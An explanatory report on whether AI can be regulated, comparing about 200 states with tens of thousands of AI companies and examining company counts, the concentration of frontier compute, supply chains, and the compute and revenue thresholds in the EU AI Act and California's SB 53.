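# Some 200 states and tens of thousands of AI companies: how the size and concentration of the industry affect who can regulate it

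## What is being compared: about 200 states and tens of thousands of AI companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising patterns or writing software. Private companies build and sell most of these systems. Governments set rules for them mainly through national law, which applies to the people and firms under one government's authority, and through international agreements between states. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a software company in Shenzhen or San Francisco generally has to follow the treaty's terms only once a state has put them into its own law.

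There are about 200 states, and the best-known estimates of the number of AI companies run from about 35,000 to about 75,000. From this contrast one can build an argument that AI is unusually hard to govern:

- **P1:** Treaties bind states, of which there are about 200.
- **P2:** Tens of thousands of private firms make and sell AI.
- **P3:** Rules on AI achieve something only if they reach those firms.
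- **P4:** A technology in the hands of many private firms is harder to bring under rules than one in the hands of a few governments.
- **Conclusion:** AI is harder to govern than technologies that governments hold, such as nuclear weapons.

People who make the argument from numbers often leave P4 unstated, although the argument depends mostly on it. The contrast in the conclusion is also less sharp than it looks, since private industry had a large part in some of the earlier technologies, especially chemicals. One standard reply to the argument is that states already govern the firms within their borders, so a treaty among 200 parties can reach any number of companies through national law. Another is that only a few firms, perhaps a dozen or two, can train the models that people fear could cause the gravest harm, so most of the tens of thousands are irrelevant.

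These replies do not depend on each other. The first could be right even if every AI company is dangerous, and the second could be right even if states are rather bad at governing firms in general. Before weighing either, one needs to know what the two numbers count, and the larger one is very uncertain.

### The layers of the industry

An AI company is a firm that sells AI products, services or infrastructure. A bank that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions is not an AI company, even if it relies heavily on the chatbot. AI companies do very different kinds of work and can be grouped into four layers, each of which buys from the one below it.

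The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train large AI models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. The second layer is the cloud, where companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with processors and rent out access to them. The third layer is models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the long computation that sets those numbers using large amounts of data. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China work mainly at this layer. The top layer is applications, the products that customers see, such as a tool that drafts legal letters or one that estimates the damage to a car from photographs. Some companies work at every layer. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data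 centres, trains models and sells applications.

The law classifies these organisations by what they do with a model or a product. A developer trains an AI model, and may be a company, a university or a government laboratory. A provider, in the European Union's AI Act, places a model or a system on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Suppose a start-up uses an OpenAI model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients, and sells the tool to a hospital in Lyon. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of the model. The start-up is the provider of the tool, even if it has never trained a model. The hospital is a deployer, and is the only one of the three that is not an AI company.

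A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. A model at the frontier in one year can be unremarkable two years later. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open-source", but strictly that term requires more, such as the release of the code and a free licence. People with no connection to the developer can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and a count of companies may not include any of them.

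### Counting states

The United Nations has 193 member states and two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, which brings the total to 195. Counts beyond that vary. Roughly half of the UN's members recognise Kosovo, and about a dozen states recognise Taiwan. The Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which claims Western Sahara, belongs to the African Union but not to the UN. The Cook Islands and Niue govern themselves in free association with New Zealand and sign treaties in their own names. Adding these five gives 200. Including breakaway territories that very few governments recognise, such as Northern Cyprus and Abkhazia, would raise the count slightly.

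Most of these disputes do not affect AI. Taiwan is the exception, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status keeps it out of the UN and most treaties negotiated there. The uncertainty about the number of states matters little to the argument from numbers, because the strictest of these lists differs from the total of 200 by less than 4 per cent.

### Counting AI companies

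No such agreement exists about companies. Tracxn, a firm that sells data on start-ups to investors, listed 74,958 AI companies worldwide in May 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, put the world total at about 35,000 in July 2025. The later figure is less than half the earlier one even though the industry was growing fast, so the gap must come from what each organization counted as an AI company.

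National figures have the same problem. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, said China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Earlier Chinese statements gave lower figures, of roughly 4,500 to 5,300. Some of that rise is surely real, but Li didn't define an AI company in the remarks Xinhua carried, so it is impossible to tell which companies are new and which are existing companies that have been reclassified.

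British researchers counted 5,862 AI companies in the United Kingdom for 2024. Set against the Chinese figure, this would mean that China has only about 6 per cent more AI companies than the United Kingdom, with about twenty times as many people. That is hard to believe, and the British count probably includes thousands of very small firms of a kind that the Chinese figure leaves out.

### The United Kingdom as a worked example

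The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) sets out the choices behind its count of British AI companies. A consortium led by the consultancy Perspective Economics carried out the study for the government.

The researchers could not look up AI companies in an official register, because the Standard Industrial Classification, which British authorities use to sort companies by activity, has no code for AI. Instead they drew on Glass.ai, a firm that reads company websites, news, social media and official sources by machine, and used language models to judge which firms fitted an agreed description of the sector. They then matched the results with the national company register and with commercial databases of accounts and investments. They also relied heavily on estimates for headcounts. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*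 explains that, for an earlier edition, the researchers estimated each firm's AI staff from survey answers and web data.

Whether a firm is counted thus depends heavily on how it describes itself, and firms have had good commercial reasons to mention AI. The consortium tightened its criteria because of what it called a "proliferation of references to artificial intelligence" in company marketing. Even so, its count rose by 58 per cent in a year, from 3,713 to 5,862. New companies explain only part of this increase of 2,149, as founders registered about 650 AI companies in 2023, the peak year. Better coverage of websites presumably explains some of the rest. The count also gained 165 large, long-established firms, partly because they had begun to sell AI services and partly because they had begun to describe their existing products as AI. One of the consortium's examples is the London Stock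 Exchange Group, which sells analytics tools that use AI.

This is why the researchers separate dedicated from diversified firms. A dedicated AI company earns its main revenue from its own AI product, service, platform or hardware, while a diversified one sells AI as part of a broader business. In 2024 there were 3,292 dedicated firms (56 per cent of the total) and 2,570 diversified firms (44 per cent). One table in the study gives 2,750 diversified firms, evidently a slip, since only the lower figure fits the total. The British total falls by nearly half if only dedicated firms count as AI companies.

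The researchers left out adopters, firms that only use AI products developed by others, but admitted that this line has become hard to draw. A company that uses a bought-in model to write its reports faster is an adopter, while one that sells the same model in a new interface has developed a product and is counted. Where the line falls greatly affects the total because adopters are so numerous. The UK has some 1.4 million businesses with at least one employee, and if one in ten of them used AI, counting them would add about 140,000 names to a list of fewer than 6,000. In China, according to Li, over 30 per cent of manufacturers with yearly turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. British officials study adopters separately, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). A law that places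 duties on deployers extends to this much larger group, whose size can't be estimated from a count of AI companies.

What kind of firms, then, are the 5,862? Mostly tiny ones. Seventy per cent have fewer than ten staff, and 5 per cent have 250 or more. The revenue runs the other way, as the UK government figures for 2024 show (the last column is simple division):

| Size of firm | Number of firms | Estimated AI revenue | Average per firm |
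|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more staff) | 320 | £20.4 billion | £64 million |
| Medium (50–249) | 532 | £1.9 billion | £3.6 million |
| Small (10–49) | 896 | £1.1 billion | £1.2 million |
| Micro (1–9) | 4,114 | £0.5 billion | £0.12 million |

The 320 large firms earn 85 per cent of the revenue, and the 4,114 micro firms earn 2 per cent. The exact amounts are uncertain because nearly all of the large firms, 296 of the 320, are diversified. For each diversified firm, the consortium estimated how many employees work on AI and assigned a matching share of the firm's revenue to AI, so much of the £20.4 billion is an estimate. But no plausible error in the method would close the gap between the large and micro firms.

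A newer edition of the study, published in October 2026, covers 2025. Its main results, according to London Business News' *Britain's AI investment boom is creating winners*, were that revenue rose by 41 per cent to £33.6 billion and AI jobs by 51 per cent to about 130,400. Investment was even more concentrated than revenue had been the year before. Dedicated AI companies raised £6.3 billion in 917 deals, and almost half of it went to two firms, the data-centre company NScale and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

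Other counts of the same country have produced different totals. Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026), in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, started from a public database of 3,280 AI-related organisations, removed the incubators and funders, kept the companies and universities, and then used Glass.ai to look for newer entrants. They ended with 4,392 entities, of which 478 had already closed. That leaves about 3,900 active at the end of 2024, two thirds of the government's number for the same year, although both teams used the same web-reading firm. The two teams also found different trends. Ashraf and colleagues found that new registrations fell from 425 in 2022 to 258 in 2023, the year in which the consortium found a record of about 650. Their forecast of 4,651 entities in total by 2030 is well below the government's count for 2024.

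Narrower definitions produce lower counts. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025), from a British network for technology founders, lists more than 2,300 venture-backed start-ups. The Data City's *Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem RTIC0095*, from a company that sells its own machine-generated industry classifications, lists 2,046 companies, the fewest of all, but puts their combined turnover at £273.8 billion. That is more than eleven times the government's revenue estimate, which covers almost three times as many firms. The most likely explanation is that The Data City counts each listed company's whole turnover, while the consortium counted only the part it could attribute to AI.

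For one medium-sized country with a good public company register, then, the number of AI companies is somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000, depending on the purpose of the count. An investor wants to know about start-ups that might take money, and a ministry wants to know how much economic activity involves AI. A regulator would want to know which firms have duties under a particular rule, but nobody compiled these lists for that purpose. Public filings would not help a regulator much either, because British law lets small companies file short accounts without a profit and loss statement. Ashraf and colleagues could find both revenue and staff numbers for only 529 of their 4,392 entities.

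### Firms per state

With 200 states, the lower global count gives 175 AI companies per state and the higher one gives 375. The argument from numbers seems to rest on this ratio, but there are several reasons not to read much into it.

Few states have anything close to the average number of AI companies. Britain has more than fifteen times the higher average, while UN members such as Tuvalu and Nauru, with about as many inhabitants as a large village or a small town, probably have none. The national and global counts are also inconsistent. The British count of 5,862 and the Chinese count of 6,200 together make up more than a third of the Academy's 35,000, without any American firms. Adding up national counts would not give a better world total, because it would count multinationals many times. In the British study, 16 per cent of the companies have their headquarters abroad.

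By the standards of ordinary government, 375 firms is not a lot. British authorities tax, inspect and license some 1.4 million employers, and AI companies make up about 0.4 per cent of them. Restaurants and building firms are far more numerous, and nobody concludes that states cannot regulate food hygiene or building safety. This does not show that states would regulate AI well, since inspectors who have long understood kitchens may not understand what a start-up's model is doing. But that difficulty comes from the technology or a lack of trained inspectors, whereas P4 was a claim about the number of companies.

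The main problem with the ratio of firms to states is that it counts every firm equally. If all 4,114 of Britain's micro AI firms closed tomorrow, the number of AI companies in the country would fall by 70 per cent, but the sector's revenue would fall by only 2 per cent. Closing Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that trains Google's most capable models, would reduce the count by just one, yet it would matter far more to someone worried about what the most powerful AI systems might do.

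Whether the number of companies matters depends on the harm. A company with four employees can make a recruitment tool that discriminates against older applicants, or an app that gives bad medical advice, so a regulator trying to prevent such harms has thousands of firms to watch. P2 states the problem fairly for harms of this kind, and the best reply is that states govern the firms within their borders. The tens of thousands matter much less for harms that only the most capable models could cause, at least as long as only the firms that trained those models control them. The argument from numbers tends to mix the two, using the number of firms that could cause the first kind of harm to support alarm about the second.

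The British researchers have found the total number of AI companies unhelpful for some purposes, so since the 2023 edition they have also tracked 25 firms they regard as strategic, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also tag each company by the technologies that appear on its website. Thirty-seven per cent of the companies offer advice on deploying AI, and 27 per cent help their customers with strategy. Only 3 per cent are tagged for developing large language models, 2 per cent for training foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), and 1 per cent for frontier models. Even 1 per cent is almost certainly too high an estimate of the share that develop frontier models, because it would mean nearly 60 such companies in Britain alone, and the researchers gave the tag to firms that apply a technology as well as to firms that develop it.

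## How many companies can train the most capable models

Company websites are a poor guide to who develops frontier models, as the British tags show. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better one. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Leading developers seldom publish the figure, but outsiders can often estimate it.

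### Why training compute keeps most companies out

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. (Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.) DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses a slightly lower compute budget, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model that Brazil or Mexico might train for itself. Such a model would be good enough for many national purposes but less capable than frontier models.

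The cost of renting chips for a training run depends on how fast they work. This estimate assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard of comparison, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, about a fifth of its highest rated speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, or some 3,200 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, close to the price that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes for Anthropic in 2024, the rent is about $14 million. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute whose databases provide much of what outsiders know about compute. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would cost about $700 million by the same arithmetic.

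This covers only the final training run. Most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer also has to pay for data and some very highly paid staff.

Companies spend such sums because the results have been fairly predictable. Under the "scaling laws" that researchers have found, a model's errors fall steadily as its developer adds compute and data. A company can therefore forecast roughly how much a bigger training run will improve its model, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, and can raise money on the forecast. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 to train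 OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. That is an 800-fold increase in about four years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

"Can train" is thus ambiguous. Hundreds of companies could find $14 million, and some that have never trained a model at 10^25 FLOP could do so next year. Very few can afford to repeatedly spend fifty times as much on a model that a rival may overtake within months. A list of companies that have trained large models will therefore omit some that could have and include some that can't keep up.

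### Counting the developers

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Sorting them by developer and home state (the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters) gives this:

| Home state | Developers, with number of models | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
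| China | Zhipu AI (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

Twelve organisations in four countries trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. To find the models, Epoch's researchers checked the releases of companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, then searched leaderboards (including two that focus on Chinese models) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This search would miss any model that its developer never disclosed.

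For some of the 33, the developer disclosed enough for Epoch to estimate training compute with the rule above, or by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run. For many others, Epoch had to estimate it from test scores. The researchers took models whose training compute they knew and fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each of several standard tests. They then used each curve to find the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score, and took the median. Because newer training methods get more out of each operation, they fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They did not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computing while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

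To check the method, the researchers left out one model with known training compute at a time and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with most errors between 1.1 and 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and if that estimate were too high by the average factor, the model would fall below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch also names 22 other models that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

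The number of organisations is more robust than the number of models, because most of the large developers have several models on the list. It depends more on the compute threshold. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP removes Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia, leaving eight developers.

A bigger weakness is that the list stops in mid-2025 and includes companies that have since stopped competing, such as Inflection, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. A newer table from Epoch AI, which runs to June 2026, adds one developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, bringing the total to thirteen. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, falls 3 per cent short of the threshold. But most of the 2026 models in the table have no compute estimate. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an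 annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, the size of their training data and the length of training for several of their largest models. The count by compute is therefore becoming harder to update, and the difference between thirteen and twelve or fifteen means little.

One can also count developers by the capability of their models. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. By June 2026, at least nine developers had a model that scored about 149 or higher. Five are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai). DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the compute list because the available estimates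 put their models under 10^25 FLOP. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability at the top of the range too. GPT-5 outscores Grok 4 by three points, although Epoch's estimates, which it acknowledges are speculative, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about an eighth as much compute.

Finally, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a relative test, under which a model is near the frontier if its training took more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. A tenth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch's two tables, only five companies have a model at or above that level: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Google only just qualifies, with a model from 2023. Epoch puts that model's successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, well below that level and has no figures for Google's newest models. Meta qualifies with a model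 that was still in training when Epoch made its estimate.

Depending on the test, only five, nine or thirteen companies can train the most capable models, compared with the 35,000 or 75,000 AI companies in the global counts. The tests identify different firms, and a rule that uses compute to find the most capable models would have missed DeepSeek.

### Owning computing power and using it

A developer needs access to a great many chips but doesn't have to own them. Ownership is concentrated among the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together held just over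 5 per cent, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad, so their real access is greater, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. OpenAI has mainly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. At Google and Meta, the frontier laboratories share the company's chips with the systems that rank videos and choose advertisements, and at Google also with outside customers. A list of major chip owners would therefore omit two of the leading developers and include Oracle, which isn't known for training frontier models.

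In September 2026 Epoch published estimates of how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, a quantity of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip. The last two columns are simple arithmetic:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 0.081 |
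| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 0.222 |

Some rows of the table rest on better evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia had been selling. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, was within 6 per cent of the first. The main source for Anthropic is a memo about its capacity that OpenAI, a rival, sent to investors, so it is not neutral. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how Google and Meta divide their chips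 between their AI laboratories and other uses.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's share. The table's last column lists these squares. The inverse of the index is the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. For example, four firms with a quarter each would have an index of 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and its inverse is four. Here the index is 0.222 and its inverse is about 4.5. Uncertainty in the estimates hardly affects this result. Putting Google DeepMind at the top of its interval, with the other four unchanged, lowers it only to 4.1.

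The figure covers only the five companies, so it could never have exceeded five. It shows that none of them is far larger than the others, but it does not estimate the number of frontier developers worldwide because it excludes Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and all other developers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take months to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running and the five had 38 per cent of them. If it was six months, 12 million were running and the five had 51 per cent, so the conclusion depends on the length of the delay. The rest of the chips run recommendation systems, cheaper language models, image generators, scientific software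 and much else.

Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, and perhaps ten million were running outside the five. Enough chips therefore exist to train another GPT-4. But newcomers struggle to rent enough of them at once, because they compete with customers who already earn money from them, and to hire people who know how to use them. This helps explain why there are so few frontier developers.

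### The suppliers upstream

The same index can show how concentrated the developers' suppliers are. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected it for each layer of the industry as of July 2026, using the conventional scale on which a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The last column turns the scores into equal-sized firms:

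| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

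Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC does nine tenths of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit. It also manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

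Chip design is the only upstream step where concentration may be easing. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of AI processors. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at only a little over 60 per cent, with much of the rest coming from processors that Google and Amazon design. The two percentages measure different things. Google and Amazon have also designed chips largely for their own data centres. A wider choice of designers does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of their chips as well.

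The top row of the table is the least reliable because it rests on a single day's traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That traffic excludes anyone who uses ChatGPT or pays OpenAI directly. Akimitsu also reports an index of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. That calculation gives each of 164 models the same weight, however much it cost to train, and few of the 164 can have been among the most capable in the world. The releases were far more concentrated by country, with Chinese organisations accounting for 48 per cent of the models and American ones for 41 per cent.

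China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a large price rise would hardly affect the buyer. The danger, Akimitsu argues, is that the supplier stops delivering, because a manufacturer can't make the chip at any price without the metal. The same is true of ASML's machines. If the number of frontier developers rose from a dozen to fifty next year, all fifty would still depend on chips from TSMC or one of its very few competitors.

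### Whether the number will grow

*Sovereign by necessity?*, citing Epoch's work, reports that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and by 3.5 times a year since 2020. But matching an older model gets cheaper over time. According to the paper, a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions three years earlier. The cost falls because chips improve and because better training methods need fewer operations for the same result.

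Suppose that a frontier model costs $100 million today. Suppose also that the cost of matching it falls tenfold every three years, which is one reading of "tens of millions" to "single-digit millions", while the cost of the newest frontier model grows at the slower of the two rates:

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of that year's frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
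| 1 | $46 million | $240 million |
| 2 | $22 million | $580 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | $4.6 million | $3.3 billion |

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), describe two effects of increased compute efficiency. The "access effect" is that more organisations can afford a given level of performance. In the example, a company with $5 million can do in the fourth year what takes $100 million now. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets more for their money, including the companies that already had the most. A company that still spends $100 million in the fourth year gets about twenty times as much for it as today, and one that spends $3.3 billion that year gets thirty-three times as much as the company spending $100 million. The companies that spend most will therefore tend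 to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

Epoch's capability table includes an example of the access effect. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 147, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier and trained with roughly eight times the compute, scores 142. Both compute figures are estimates, and one pair of models can't establish a rate, but if anything the comparison suggests that the figures in the middle column of the table fall too slowly.

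Whether to expect more companies thus depends on what they must be able to do. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the middle column matters, and the number of companies that can reach that level will only rise. Epoch AI expects the number of models above a fixed threshold of this kind to reach the hundreds by 2030. If safety depends instead on whether defenders have better models than attackers, the right-hand column matters more, and growth there is much less certain. Historically, a median of three models a year have come within a tenth of the largest training run. Epoch's central projection for 2030 is 11, with a plausible range of 3 to 56, and several of those models could come from the same company.

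Caputo describes how the leaders' advantage could shrink even at the frontier. Extra pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) might begin to bring smaller returns, perhaps because developers are running out of good text. The leading models would then stop improving much, and others would catch up to what Caputo calls the "pretraining frontier". The leaders would also need fewer new chips, so chips would become cheaper and easier to get, and more newcomers could enter. Researchers at the large companies would see a chance to get ahead and leave to found their own companies. Caputo's counterargument is that companies may find new uses for computing power, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, producing artificial training data, or automating research itself. Firms with the most chips would then keep their lead.

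Evidence since early 2025, when Caputo was writing, supports the conclusion better than the mechanism. Some catching up has happened. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. But demand for chips did not weaken. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch noted in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the leaders by getting more out of fewer chips, while American export controls limited what they could buy.

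Researchers have left to found their own laboratories, and investors have given them a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By the arithmetic above, $2 billion would rent enough chips for more than a hundred training runs of 10^25 FLOP, but for fewer than three the size of Grok 4's. It is 4 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. New laboratories like these can easily pass a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, but to stay near the frontier they would need a much cheaper method or a lot more money.

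There are also signs that computing power could become concentrated in fewer companies. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five, though Epoch doubts that growth can continue at this pace without an economic transformation. Meanwhile, xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first large data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. The first centre alone held roughly half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025. xAI is building more capacity, so it is not necessarily leaving the field, but the deal suggests that a developer can decide its chips are worth more to a rival.

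All of this assumes that a training run needs one organisation with a large supply of chips. Spreading a run over several sites doesn't by itself change that. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, but each company controlled its whole run. The number of possible developers would change much more if strangers could pool small amounts of hardware over the internet.

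Some groups have trained models across distant sites on a modest scale. The main obstacle is communication, because chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, over connections far faster than the public internet. In decentralised training, each site works alone for many steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. In 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants who needed no permission to join. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10^23. Compute grew eightfold between the two runs, in under two years, but Covenant-72B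 still used only a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP and about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4.

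## How a legal threshold decides how many firms are regulated

Five, nine or thirteen companies can train the most capable models, depending on the test used to count them. A legislature that writes such a test into law is choosing which firms to regulate. A British law, for example, could cover a handful of frontier developers, thousands of AI companies, or the far larger number of businesses that use AI.

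Legislators who want to single out the most capable models have several quantities to choose from:

- an absolute amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP;
- training compute relative to the largest run so far, such as anything above a tenth of it;
- the size of the developer, usually its revenue or staff;
- what the model can do, as measured in tests;
- how many people or businesses use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, works this way, with extra duties for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

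### What the laws say

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results or how widely businesses use it.

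Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded that figure, about ten times as many as it listed above 10^25 FLOP.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates,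 exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year count as large frontier developers and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill late in its drafting, in 2025, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The figure had risen to $500 million by September, when the committee analysed the bill again.

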